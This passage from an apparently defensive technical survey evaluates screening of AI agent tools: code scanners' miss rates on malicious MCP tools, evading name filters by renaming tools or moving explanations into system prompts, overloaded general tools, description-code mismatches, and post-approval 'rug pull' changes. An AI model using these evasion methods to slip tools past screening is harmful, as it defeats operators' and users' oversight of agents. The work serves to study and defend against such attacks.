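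| What the author must change to evade it | Working code | A label | Wording that still has to influence the model |
| Matches with harmless items | Rare | Very common | Fairly common, e.g. "You MUST call this function first" |
| New attacks | Mostly missed | Caught if the definition is honest and plain | Mostly missed |

A word filter beats a malware signature only when tool definitions are honest. It can recognise a tool that runs commands, even one nobody has seen before, as long as the author has described it plainly.

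### Scanning the code behind the definition

The closest counterpart to a malware signature would be a pattern in a tool's implementation. Hu and colleagues tested how well existing scanners, including some made for ordinary malware, find harmful code in tools. They used language models to produce malicious tools with 13 kinds of behaviour, grouped by whether the tool steals information, tampers with it or stops the agent from working properly.

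The researchers had 1,300 standalone tools, 100 for each behaviour, that did nothing else. They also embedded the behaviours in 5,727 real tools from public directories, about 440 for each behaviour. One email tool, for example, still sent the user's messages but first passed a copy to an outsider. The researchers ran 130 of the embedded tools by hand, and every one did both its advertised job and the hidden one.

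The embedded tools kept their original interfaces, so a filter that reads only definitions would treat each of the 5,727 malicious tools the same as the harmless tool it was made from. If it flagged 10% of the originals, it would also flag 10% of the malicious versions.

Hu and colleagues did not test definition filters. They tested six scanners that examine code:

- VirusTotal submits a file to a large collection of antivirus products. The researchers counted a tool as detected if at least one product flagged it.
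- Bandit and Semgrep search source code for insecure or suspicious patterns.
- Tencent A.I.G, Cisco MCP Scanner and AntGroup MCPScan are made for agent tools and use a language model as well as code analysis.

To measure false alarms, the researchers used another 4,846 real tools from 1,147 code repositories. They also computed results for a combined scanner that flags whatever any of the six scanners flags. The miss rates below are averages over the 13 behaviours, and the last column shows the share of harmless repositories that were flagged.

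| Scanner | Standalone tools missed | Embedded tools missed | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Bandit | 41.2% | 13.5% | 62.8% |
| Semgrep | 98.8% | 56.7% | 17.3% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59.1% | 63.1% | 37.7% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 69.8% | 63.0% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85.4% | 62.7% | 36.1% |
| All six combined | 25.5% | 7.6% | 65.6% |

VirusTotal flagged none of the standalone tools and only four of the 1,300 embedded tools that the researchers submitted. It also raised no false alarms. This result is expected from signatures, since the tools were new and no antivirus company could have taken a pattern from them. Many antivirus products also use heuristics, which evidently didn't recognise the tools either.

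Bandit flagged 62.8% of the harmless repositories, so its much higher detection rate overstates how well it finds malicious code. It looks for insecure programming, which is common in legitimate tools, and it would probably have flagged many of the embedded tools before anyone added malicious code to them. The scanners from Tencent and AntGroup flagged about 37% of the embedded tools and about the same share of the harmless repositories, so their results gave almost no information about whether a tool had hidden malicious code.

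Cisco's scanner also caught 37% of the embedded tools, but it flagged only seven of the 1,147 harmless repositories. In the imaginary directory from earlier, with 50 harmful tools among 10,000, these rates would give 18 or 19 true alarms and about 61 false ones. Roughly one alarm in four would be correct, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for Cisco's pattern rules on agent sessions. This estimate is rough because the false positive rate is per repository, not per tool. The scanner would also miss more than 30 of the harmful tools.

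Combining the scanners greatly reduced the misses. The combination caught about 540 more malicious tools than Bandit alone and flagged only 33 more harmless repositories, though Bandit had already flagged 720. Compared with Cisco's scanner, the combination cut the misses among embedded tools from 63.0% to 7.6% but raised the number of harmless repositories flagged from 7 to 753. In the imaginary directory, it would find 46 of the 50 harmful tools and raise about 6,500 false alarms.

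Two of the researchers inspected 200 tools that the combined scanner had flagged in the harmless set and found no explicit malicious behaviour, so most of these were probably false alarms.

The paper gives the combined scanner an accuracy of 81.4%, the highest it reports. But 86% of the test items were malicious, so a scanner that flagged every item would have been more accurate, at 86%.

The averages also hide large differences between behaviours. These are the combined scanner's miss rates:

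| What the tool does | Standalone missed | Embedded missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the user's prompt and the agent's activity to an outsider | 5% | 9.3% |
| Saves the same information in a local file for later theft | 67% | 4.3% |
| Sends local files to an outsider | 4% | 7.5% |
| Searches for passwords and access keys | 8% | 4.3% |
| Uses stolen access keys | 0% | 5.0% |
| Adds false records to the agent's memory or knowledge base | 10% | 3.4% |
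| Deletes local files | 39% | 13.8% |
| Deletes database records | 12% | 13.4% |
| Downloads an attacker's program | 2% | 5.4% |
| Overloads the processor | 8% | 5.2% |
| Overloads the graphics processor | 85% | 21.5% |
| Delays its response | 16% | 5.7% |
| Encrypts files so that the agent can't use them | 76% | 0.5% |

The scanners did well when a standalone tool contacted an outside address, which leaves an obvious trace in the code. They did worse on some malicious tools whose code could also belong to a legitimate tool. Many legitimate tools delete a file or save their input to a log, and these tools were malicious because nobody had requested those actions. A signature for deleting files would also match every legitimate tool that does so.

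Language models wrote all of the malicious code from short descriptions of each behaviour, and a single model wrote the code in the embedded tools. Attackers who write their own code and test it against these scanners first would probably evade them more often than the tools in the study did, though careless attackers might evade them less often.

Cisco's scanner missed 99 of the 100 standalone tools that saved the user's information to a local file, but only 9.5% of the real tools with the same behaviour embedded in them. False alarms can't explain the difference, because the scanner raised hardly any. Hu and colleagues suggest that malicious code can be easier to notice when it doesn't fit the code around it. Saving a list to a file is unremarkable on its own, but a tool for managing subscriptions has no obvious reason to keep a hidden copy of its users' details. The researchers recommend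 that future scanners compare a tool's description with its code to find such discrepancies.

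## Renaming a tool, and what it costs the evader

Because a definition filter can't tell apart two tools with the same definition, an evader can keep a tool's code and change only the definition. The argument needs two premises:

1. The filter's decision depends on nothing but the definition.
2. Whoever writes the definition can change it without changing the code.

An evader can therefore get any code past the filter by attaching a definition that the filter accepts, unless the filter rejects every definition.

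Name-based screening checks only what a tool is called, so anyone who writes their own tools can evade it by renaming them. Renaming doesn't help an evader when the screener controls which code each name runs, as with an allow list of reviewed functions. Otherwise, it takes little work. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, gave every tool a neutral name such as `function_01` and used an adapter to translate the model's calls back, so the tools themselves didn't change. They did this to make agents more reliable, but an evader could do the same.

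### A measure of the filter's strength

The evader needs a definition that passes the filter and that the model can still understand. The model relies largely on the definition to work out when to call the tool and with what arguments. If the only renamed definitions that passed were ones the model couldn't understand, the tool would be useless, and a filter that only checks words could prevent misuse.

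How far this objection succeeds is a matter of degree, and it can be written as a formula. Let U(d) be the share of attempts in which the agent does what the evader wants when the tool has definition d. Let D be the set of all possible definitions and A the set of definitions that the filter accepts. Then:

cost of renaming = (highest U(d) in D) − (highest U(d) in A)

Suppose an agent completes a forbidden task in 95% of attempts when the tool is named `run_command`, but the filter rejects that name. The agent succeeds in 30% of attempts with one definition that the filter accepts and in 80% with another. The evader will use the better one, so the filter lowers the success rate by 15 percentage points. A drop of zero would mean that the filter only makes the evader choose different words, while a drop of 95 points would mean that it stops the misuse completely.

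Experiments usually test one replacement definition, which may not be the best one available. If the original definition was about as good as any and the filter would accept the replacement, the measured loss is the most an evader would have to accept. None of the experiments below included a filter, so they show how much models depend on names, not how well any particular filter works.

### How much models depend on names

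The most direct evidence comes from Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. (The title refers to methods that reduce tool errors under one set of definitions but increase them under others.) They took about 1,000 requests from two public test sets and gave the model a list of at most ten tools for each, including the correct one. One version of the test used the correct tool's original definition, and another changed only its name, to one that shared no content words with the original. For example, `book_flight` became `trip_reservation` but kept the description "Book a flight for a specific destination".

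Most of the paper is about smaller models, but an appendix gives error rates for four recent strong ones, which the researchers ran without extended reasoning:

| Model | Original definition | New name | New description | New name, description and parameter names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6% | 31.4% | 14.6% | 39.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6% | 25.6% | 11.7% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9% | 26.7% | 10.1% | 34.3% |
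| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 19.6% | 9.1% | 28.4% |

The last column counts wrong arguments as well as wrong tools, while the others count only wrong tools, including tools that don't exist.

A new name alone raised the error rate by 16 to 23 points, three to four times as much as a new description did. The objection is therefore partly right, since names affect even strong models that are given an accurate description. But GPT-6.1 Sol still chose the right tool 80% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 69%. A filter that forced an evader to use such names would make the misuse less reliable but would not prevent it.

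How much renaming a tool reduces an agent's reliability depends on the task. If a task needs three correct choices in a row and errors are independent, renaming lowers GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate from 0.961³ = 89% to 0.804³ = 52%. If the task needs only one correct choice and the agent can retry once, its success rate with the new name is 1 − 0.196² = 96%, the same as its first-try rate with the original name. Errors are probably not independent, because a model that misjudges a name once may well do so again. But an agent that calls a nonexistent tool usually gets an error message and can reread the list. Qi and colleagues tested single requests and left longer sessions to later work.

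To find out why the errors occur, the researchers also removed the tool list and asked six open models, ten times for each request, which tool they would call. A model's most common answer made up 61% to 78% of its answers on average, so the models had fairly firm expectations about what a tool would be called. The researchers then offered an equivalent tool with a different name and a reworded description. Llama 3.1 8B made errors on 18% of the requests where its expectation was weakest and 79% of those where it was strongest. When the tool matched the expectation, the error rate stayed at about 5% or 6%, however strong the expectation was.

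Renaming should therefore hinder an evader most when the tool is one that every model knows, such as one that sends email. Rejecting those tools would also do the most harm, because so many honest agents need them. A model is less likely to have firm expectations about a specialised tool, so renaming one probably hinders the evader less.

The evader can also choose a name closer to the original than the ones in this test. Qi and colleagues trained a classifier to detect, from a model's internal activity, a conflict between the tool list and the model's expectation. Its scores run from 0 to 1, and for Llama 3.1 8B they averaged 0.24 for the expected tool, 0.41 for a recognisable paraphrase and 0.81 for an unrelated name. Among the conflicting cases, higher scores went with more errors, so a paraphrase probably causes far fewer errors than the table suggests. A screener can add paraphrases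 to the forbidden list, but each addition will also match more legitimate tools.

Many filters check a tool's description and parameters as well as its name, so an evader may have to change all three. Qi and colleagues published enough detail about two smaller models to compare the effects. Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tool or gave wrong arguments on 32% of requests with the original definition, 57% with a new name, and 60% with all three changed. For Qwen 3.5 9B, the figures were 29%, 54% and 57%. Changing the description and parameters as well as the name therefore added only a few points. However, the new descriptions were not written to get past a filter. The one for an email tool still mentioned delivering a message, and avoiding every such word might cause more errors.

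Models depend on names in much the same way when they read program code. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced only the meaningful names in programs. GPT-4o's score for summarising the purpose of a class (a unit of code) fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. Accuracy at predicting a program's output also fell, from 85.7% to 76.1% on one test set, even though the names don't affect the output.

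### Names that carry no meaning, or the wrong one

An evader could also use a name that reveals nothing. Whether the model can still use the tool then depends on the description. *Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025), which turns questions about 11 databases into tasks for agents, replaced every tool and parameter name with a label such as `func_12`. In one version of the benchmark, each question has its own tool with a specific description, such as "Get free meal count ratio for a given county", and replacing the names lowered performance by only 3%. In the other two versions, which use more generic tools, such as one that filters a table, performance fell to nearly zero.

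Renaming couldn't have lowered those agents' scores much, because even with the original names they completed at most 17% of the tasks in the two generic versions, compared with up to 50% in the specific one. They used GPT-4o and other models of its generation, so current agents would probably do better.

The result is still bad for a filter that reads only names, because an opaque name barely reduced performance when the description was good. A filter that also reads descriptions can reject a plain description of a forbidden function, and a vague description may leave the model unable to use the tool. A screener could also reject opaque names and require an informative description. The evader would then have to write a plausible description, which even scanners that use language models can miss.

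Hiding a tool behind the name of a different one is riskier for the evader. In *RRTL*, Liu, Cui and Zhang (2025) gave seven reasoning models 55 requests and a set of tools, some with misleading names but unchanged functions and parameters. The models failed on 36% of the requests on average. The best was OpenAI's o1-preview, at 13%, and the worst was Kimi k1.5, at 80%. These rates include any failures that would have happened with correct names, and all seven models are from 2024 or early 2025. Still, the results suggest that reasoning doesn't remove the dependence on names, which matters because Qi and colleagues ran the strong models without reasoning.

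Other studies found smaller effects. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) tested seven models under four kinds of disturbance. Changes to the tool interface did the least harm, lowering the average score from 0.979 without disturbance to 0.918. Corrupted or incomplete tool results lowered the average to 0.455.

Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, had five models choose among equivalent tools that differed in only one part of their metadata. In the comparisons with three tools, the tool's name had a clear effect in about one case in five, and the parameters did in most. The names in each comparison were forms that developers use, so models seem nearly as likely to choose a tool with an ordinary alternative name as one with the usual name. But because the tools were equivalent, the experiment didn't test whether models could find a renamed tool among unrelated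 ones.

Small models are much more sensitive to renaming. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), a few wrong characters in the tool names cut Llama 3.1 8B's rate of correct tool selection from 58.1% to 37.1%, even with the descriptions intact. The paper also presents a method that uses only the tools' descriptions to generate names familiar to a given model. If software can find such names automatically, the best name an evader can get past the screen is likely to work better than the deliberately unfamiliar names used in most of these experiments.

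### Who can restore the meaning

Renaming a tool is less of a disadvantage for an evader who can tell the model what the tool does or train it to pay less attention to names.

Training of this kind goes back at least to Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Hammer*. They replaced the function and parameter names in a test set with random strings. The performance of a small tool-calling model dropped sharply, although the descriptions contained everything it needed. They then trained their own models, also called Hammer, on examples with randomly replaced names, so that the models had to learn from the descriptions. Renaming lowered these models' performance much less.

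Later work shows that such training helps but doesn't solve the problem. In tests by Qi and colleagues, training on altered tool and parameter names reduced Llama 3.1 8B's errors with new names from 50.4% to 35.3%, but the model did slightly worse when the description changed instead. Tajdini and colleagues pointed out that training on many sets of names still doesn't require a model to treat equivalent tools alike. Their method shows the model two versions of the same tool list and penalises it when its choices differ. An ordinary trained agent's accuracy fell by nearly 25% when the changes were of a kind not in its training data, and the new method recovered 10.5%.

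Which of these remedies an evader can use depends on who wrote the definition:

| Case | Improve the description | Explain the tool in the system prompt | Train the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside author deceives the user | Yes | No | No |
| The operator wants the misuse | Yes | Yes | Only if the provider offers training |
| The definition is honest, and a user or planted text causes the misuse | No | No | No |

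An outside author can write a better description but can't normally change the system prompt or the model. Often they don't need to, because they can hide the harm in the code, keep a plain, honest-looking name, and evade the filter without extra effort. They may care about whether the model prefers the malicious tool to its competitors, and the description and parameters influence that more than the name does.

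The operator has the most freedom, because it can give a tool an uninformative definition and explain the tool in the system prompt, which a definition filter doesn't read. None of these studies measured how well this works. It probably works well, because the model receives both texts together, and Elder and colleagues found that a good description can make up for an empty name. The operator also chooses the other tools on the list. When Elder and colleagues removed 90% of the tools in the version with specific tools, the GPT-4o agent's completion rate rose from 50% to 71%.

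A provider that runs the model can also read the system prompt and could apply the filter to it. But the operator still needs only one wording that the filter accepts and the model can interpret. Evasion stays hard only if the filter rejects every wording the model can interpret, and there are far more of these than anyone can list.

Training the model is a less important way for operators to evade screening. Operators who buy access to a model can train it only as far as the provider allows. They can train a downloaded model freely, but then no provider is screening the tools.

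The renaming argument doesn't apply when the tool's definition is accurate. A user who wants the office assistant to leak a file can't rename `read_file` and has no reason to, since the filter has already accepted it.

### Honest developers rename tools too

Developers often give the same function different names and parameters. In a collection of 367,174 MCP tools, Li and colleagues found 169 records named `send_email`, with 78 different sets of parameters among them. Such differences affect which tool a model picks. When two email tools differed only in the name of the recipient field, the five models tested chose `recipient_id` over `to` in 1% to 10% of trials, and `receiver` over `to` in 35% to 51%. The models also tended to prefer tools whose descriptions explained the parameters.

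One name can also cover different functions. Lin and colleagues give the example of `parse_data`, which may read one file format in one program and a different format in another. Companies also revise their tools, and directories combine tools from many servers. An agent can therefore call the wrong tool with no attacker involved, and a screener can't treat an unusual name as a sign of evasion.

These everyday errors give model developers a good reason to make their models less dependent on names. Qi and colleagues propose EscapeGuard, which detects a conflict between a model's expectation and the tool list and then strengthens the model's attention to the definitions. With EscapeGuard, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose a wrong tool on 3.4% of requests with the original names and 4.3% with the new ones, reducing the difference from about 23 points to less than one. A provider that adopted such a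 method would make its agents more reliable for honest customers, but it would also remove most of the extra errors evaders face when they rename tools to get past a name filter.

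## Tools that can do more than their definitions suggest

An operator may not need to rename a tool to get a capability past a name filter. The office assistant's `run_command` has an accurate definition, "Run a command in the terminal", but the `command` argument determines whether a call lists the files in a folder or deletes them. *Semantic overloading* means that one tool definition covers many effects, and the arguments or circumstances determine which ones occur.

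False labelling is a different problem. A tool that is described as returning a weather forecast but looks up exchange rates is falsely labelled, even if it can do very little. Comparing the definition with the code would reveal that mistake, but it would reveal no such mistake in `run_command`.

### One verdict for many effects

Let A be the set of arguments that a tool t permits, and S the set of situations in which an agent might call it, such as which files exist and whose account is in use. If e(a, s) is the set of effects of calling the tool with argument a in situation s, then:

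effects(t) = ⋃ e(a, s), over all a in A and s in S

A name filter can only accept or reject this whole union. If the union contains both work the user needs and effects the screener wants to prevent, accepting the tool allows the misuse and rejecting it blocks the work. A better word list wouldn't help, because whether a call is misuse depends on arguments the model hasn't written yet when the screener reads the definition. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that mcp-sec-audit doesn't check for parameter manipulation at run time.

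A shell, the program that runs terminal commands, is the extreme case. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the documentation for a shell tool that Claude models can use, lists the "ability to run any shell command" among the tool's features. A database tool that accepts any query is similar, since the same parameter can hold a request to read one salary or to delete the whole table, if the database account permits both. Even `fetch_url`, a tool for downloading, can send information out, because a web request delivers the address to the server and the address can contain data.

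Developers have good reasons to build general tools. The internet company Cloudflare has an interface with more than 2,500 operations, covering services from domain names to file storage. In Cloudflare's *Code Mode*, an agent can use all of them through two tools, `search` to find an operation and `execute` to run a short program that the agent writes. The idea began when the company tried turning MCP tools into a programming interface and asking the model to write code for it, according to Cloudflare engineer Luuk Hofman, quoted in InfoQ (2026). By Cloudflare's count, the two general tools take up about 1,000 tokens of the model's context, while 2,594 separate tools would take up about 1,170,000, or 244,000 if their schemas listed only the required parameters.

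This saving removes almost all the information a definition screener could use. A filter could at least try to distinguish a tool that lists domain records from one that deletes them when there were thousands of separate definitions, but it can only accept or reject `execute` as a whole, with every operation it allows. Cloudflare warns developers that "code execution does not replace authorization", so they still need to enforce permissions behind the general tool. In Cloudflare's design, the model's program has no direct network access by default and never receives the account's credentials.

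Coding agents are also moving toward a few general-purpose tools. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes how the company built several features, including an agent's memory, from its shell and text-editor tools. In *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash*, Schmid describes removing every tool from an agent except a shell and a media viewer. In this informal test by one developer, the agent completed about as many tasks as before. A filter that rejected every shell tool would leave an agent like Schmid's with only the media viewer.

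### Narrowing the schema

A developer can shrink the union by permitting fewer arguments. In a JSON schema, the keyword `enum` restricts a parameter to a fixed list of values:

```json
"command": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["run_tests", "show_status"]
}
```

A reviewer can now read the code behind two commands instead of imagining every possible one. In the made-up filter from earlier, `run_command` no longer matches the pattern for unrestricted parameters, so the confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and the score from 45 to 30, below the threshold of 40. As before, this is safe only if the code enforces the schema.

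Some parameters matter more than others. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, call an argument *authority-bearing* if its value can change what a tool acts on, where data goes, whose account the tool uses or how something runs. In the five-tool example, `command`, `path`, `url` and `recipient` all qualify. A developer might narrow them like this:

| Tool | Permitted values | What the agent can still do | What the user loses |
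|---|---|---|---|
| `run_command` | Two commands | Run the tests and show the status | Every other command |
| `read_file` | Five shared documents | Read those documents | New files, until someone adds them |
| `write_file` | One drafts file | Replace the drafts with any text | Saving anywhere else |
| `fetch_url` | Three pages | Download those pages | The rest of the web |
| `send_message` | Four colleagues | Send them any text | New contacts |

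If all four colleagues work for the company, the agent can no longer send a private file to a stranger through `send_message` or put data into a web address. It can still send a document to a colleague who shouldn't see it, because no fixed list can cover the `text` of a useful message. The effects of `run_tests` also still depend on what the project's test files contain.

These restrictions would make the assistant much less useful. Replacing the fixed lists with rules could preserve more of its usefulness, but rules are harder to get right. After researchers reported the flaw in Markdownify, the tool that converts web pages, a contributor limited it to ordinary web addresses outside private networks. Shi, Fu and colleagues call this change a mitigation rather than a fix, and report that a user then pointed out that the check was minimal and that people could bypass it in ways already known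 from an earlier project.

Another approach is to split a general tool into many narrow ones, whose definitions take up more of the model's context. Cloudflare's figures work out to about 450 tokens per definition. That is negligible for an office assistant with ten tools, but the full set of 2,594 wouldn't fit in most models' context.

Narrow tools also help little if the general one remains available. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which either a standard tool or a more powerful one could complete each task. All eleven models tended to choose the powerful tools unnecessarily, and did so more often after a standard tool had failed. In the paper's own experiments, showing the models how much privilege each tool had reduced this behaviour, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not. If the user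 can do without the general tool, removing it is more reliable.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging such restrictions by how often they refuse legitimate requests and how much they burden users, as well as by the attacks they prevent. A fixed list can prevent many attacks and still do badly on the other two measures.

Narrowing, like an allow list, works best on tools whose code the company controls or has reviewed. It gives a model provider little protection against an operator that writes the code behind `run_tests`.

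### Definitions that don't match the code

Shi, Zhang and colleagues give a formal account of definitions that are vague or wrong. They write a tool as T = (D, C), where D is the definition and C the code, and compare two things:

- Φ is what the tool is for. Φ_claim is the function that the definition claims, and Φ_act is the function that the code performs.
- Ψ is the tool's effects on its surroundings. Ψ_claim contains the effects that the definition discloses, and Ψ_act contains those that actually occur.

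A tool has a *description-code inconsistency* (DCI) if:

(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or (Ψ_act ⊄ Ψ_claim)

Here ⊄ means "is not contained in". The condition on effects works in only one direction, so a definition stating that a tool may change files is consistent in this respect even if the tool never does. But the functions must match exactly.

The researchers distinguish seven subtypes, four for functions and three for side effects. They illustrate most of them with a tool that has the description "Search local files by name":

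| Subtype | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Φ_claim ⊂ Φ_act | The code also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | Φ_act ⊂ Φ_claim | The description promises a cloud search, but the code searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | Φ_claim ∩ Φ_act = ∅ | The code deletes the file |
| Ambiguous function | No single Φ_claim | The description is "Process local files", but the code only searches |
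| Excessive resource use | An undisclosed effect costs more than a set limit | The code first indexes the whole disk |
| State change | An undisclosed effect lasts after the call | The code opens the folder's permissions to everyone |
| Data leakage | An undisclosed effect sends sensitive data outside | The code uploads the search term |

By this definition, `run_command` is consistent because it is described as running commands, and it does. The malicious behaviours that Hu and colleagues hid in working tools would be inconsistencies because the tools' definitions didn't disclose them.

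The subtypes affect a name filter differently. An overclaimed function can cause a false alarm, because the filter reacts to a capability the tool doesn't have. An undeclared function or side effect can cause a miss. An ambiguous description may contain no capability words for the filter to match.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues looked for these inconsistencies in 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. They found that 2,170 tools had no description, possibly because some developers don't realise that the software kit takes descriptions from notes in the code. Their program flagged 1,907 of the remaining 17,030 tools, or 11.2% (9.93% of all the tools). Of the servers, 775 (35%) had at least one flagged tool, and just 183 accounted for 60% of the flagged tools.

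Overclaiming was the most common subtype, at 35.4% of cases, and undisclosed side effects made up 24.8%. This suggests that most mismatches come from neglected documentation, not attacks. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), which examined 10,831 servers, also found many careless definitions, including 3,449 cases in which a parameter's description didn't match the schema or code. A directory that rejected every inconsistent tool would lose about a tenth of its tools, so it would do better to return most of the inconsistent ones to their developers for correction.

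Mismatches caused by carelessness can still be dangerous. One tool in the collection by Shi, Zhang and colleagues had the description "Execute SQL queries safely on the salaries database", but its code ran any query without checking it and saved the changes. Another was described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order on a financial exchange, but it placed the order without asking. A third was described as converting a "local PDF file", but it uploaded the file to an outside service. A screener who relied on that description would classify it as a file-reading tool and miss the upload.

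### How DCIChecker compares text with code

The researchers' program, DCIChecker, first collects the material for each comparison. It finds tools by recognising four common ways of registering them in Python, and extracts each tool's name, schema and description. It then starts from the function that runs when an agent calls the tool and follows its calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep. It also lists sensitive operations, such as network requests and reads of stored secrets, with their arguments where it can determine them.

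A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the definition with this bundle of code. Language models' answers tend to follow whatever the question suggests, so DCIChecker prompts the model twice, once to confirm that the definition and code are consistent and once to find an inconsistency. If both prompts produce the same answer, including the same subtype, DCIChecker accepts it. Otherwise, it gives the model both explanations in a third prompt and uses that result.

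On 400 real tools that the researchers labelled by hand, the confirming prompt alone found only 47% of the inconsistencies. The second prompt, which looked for inconsistencies, found all of them, but 21% of its alarms were false. The full procedure found 97.5%, and 4% of its alarms were false. It needed the third prompt for 38% of the tools.

That 97.5% is probably too high for a real directory. DCIChecker had flagged half of the 400 sampled tools and cleared the other half, but in the full collection it cleared about eight tools for every one it flagged. Five of the 200 cleared tools in the sample were actually inconsistent. If the same 2.5% applied to all 15,123 cleared tools, DCIChecker would have found about 1,830 inconsistent tools and missed about 380, a detection rate of 83%. Because this estimate is based on only five misses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70%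 to 90%.

The researchers also made 280 inconsistent tools by altering consistent ones, 40 for each subtype, and ran other programs on them. They rebuilt MCPDiff, an earlier method for comparing descriptions with code, from its published description. Agent Scan is the current name of mcp-scan, the scanner that Zhao and colleagues tested. MCP-Shield also scans MCP servers, and Bandit is the code scanner from the tests on malicious tools.

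| Subtype (40 tools each) | DCIChecker | MCPDiff | Agent Scan | MCP-Shield | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | 38 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Overclaimed function | 40 | 11 | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| Misclaimed function | 40 | 12 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Ambiguous function | 26 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Excessive resource use | 40 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| State change | 39 | 26 | 12 | 1 | 8 |
| Data leakage | 40 | 38 | 5 | 1 | 31 |
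| All 280 | 263 | 112 | 69 | 8 | 58 |

The comparison is unfair because the scanners were built to find attacks and insecure code, not tools whose definitions merely overstate what they do. The low scores therefore don't show that Agent Scan or MCP-Shield is bad at its intended task, but a clean result from either is little evidence that a definition is accurate. Bandit found 31 of the 40 data leaks, but given its many false alarms on harmless repositories, it would probably have flagged much of this code even if its developers had disclosed what the code does.

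DCIChecker was weakest on ambiguous descriptions, which account for 14 of its 17 misses. A phrase such as "process local files" doesn't contradict code that searches files or code that deletes them, so the model has no clear claim to test. An evasive author could use a vague description that may get past both a word filter and a consistency check. A screener could require specific descriptions, but would then have to send back many tools from honest authors too.

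### Changes after approval

A tool can also change after the user has approved it, as the malicious server in the WhatsApp demonstration did. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for signing tool definitions, calls such a malicious change a "rug pull". In its example, a daily wallpaper tool keeps its name and version number but starts searching the user's documents for financial files and uploading them. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists other forms, including rerouting a tool to a different server and compromising software it depends on.

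Most changes are innocent, which makes malicious ones harder to notice. The version histories of 515 servers in *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) include reworded descriptions, new optional parameters and replaced tools, all from ordinary development. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) found 8,900 servers with more than one version in the public MCP registry. Of these, 40.6% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers, and 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan considers most of those moves routine, but neither the registry nor a client can tell a legitimate move from a takeover. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so it has no record of how they changed.

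Clients rarely ask the user to approve a tool again after its definition changes. Ameur and colleagues examined eight clients, software kits and scanners, partly by running them with a server that changed its `read_file` tool mid-session. The new version kept its name and description but dropped a restriction on which files it could read and added a parameter for sending data to a web address. None of the six products whose behaviour the researchers could determine asked for approval again. The editor VS Code, for example, ties approval to an identifier made from the tool's name, so the approval still applies after any change to the schema.

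The code editor Cursor had a similar flaw in how it approved whole servers. Check Point Research found that an approval applied only to the name of the server's entry in a settings file, so the command behind the name could change without a new approval prompt. Version 1.3 fixed the flaw, according to its official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025).

### What a hash detects

A client that pins a definition recomputes its fingerprint, or hash, whenever the server lists its tools, and suspends the tool if the hash has changed. Pinning detects practically any change to the text it covers, but no change to anything else:

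| What changes | Hash of the description | Hash of the whole definition | Hash of the installed package |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| The input schema | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| The code, with the same definition | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Software on which the tool depends | Missed | Missed | Detected only if the hash covers it |
| Code on a remote server | Missed | Missed | Not possible |

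The first column has a real example in mcp-scan, which pinned only descriptions up to version 0.4.5 and raised no warning when Ameur and colleagues widened a schema.

A schema change can weaken safeguards even when it looks minor. Version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, an MCP server, added a `shell` parameter to its tool for running terminal commands. The parameter lets the agent choose which program interprets the command. All old calls still worked, but a company's rules about safe commands might no longer hold, because another interpreter can give the same text a different meaning. A developer can also undo the protection of a fixed list of allowed values by adding one value to it.

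Pinning the whole definition would catch these changes, but users would also have to approve every corrected typo. Ameur and colleagues compared successive releases of 39 server packages, published from January 2025 to September 2026. A client that pinned whole definitions would have requested 2,004 new approvals, 807 of them for changes only to descriptions or titles. For the third-party servers, that is about eight requests per update. A user who gets that many will probably stop reading them.

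The researchers propose asking only when the new schema permits something that the old one did not. The client silently accepts a change to an argument when V′ ⊆ V, where V is the set of values that the approved schema permits for that argument and V′ is the set that the new one permits. (The full rule also covers default values and arguments that restrict one another.) Under this rule, the client would have asked 645 questions, compared with 1,197 using a hash of the schema alone. However, the rule ignores descriptions, so the client would silently accept a newly poisoned one.

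Of 580 schema changes that left all old calls valid, 412 permitted something new. The researchers judged that at least 76 of these added or widened an authority-bearing argument. Most of the 76 came from two packages, so they don't show how common such changes are across MCP.

The study also tested whether name-based screening can help judge updates by recognising authority-bearing arguments. A quarter of the arguments its word patterns flagged were harmless, and the patterns missed at least 40% of the authority-bearing ones. In a staged test, they missed a change that added values to the fixed list for `env`, which determined where a program would be installed, because `env` matched none of the patterns. The researchers' own rule therefore treats every argument as authority-bearing unless someone has marked it as harmless.

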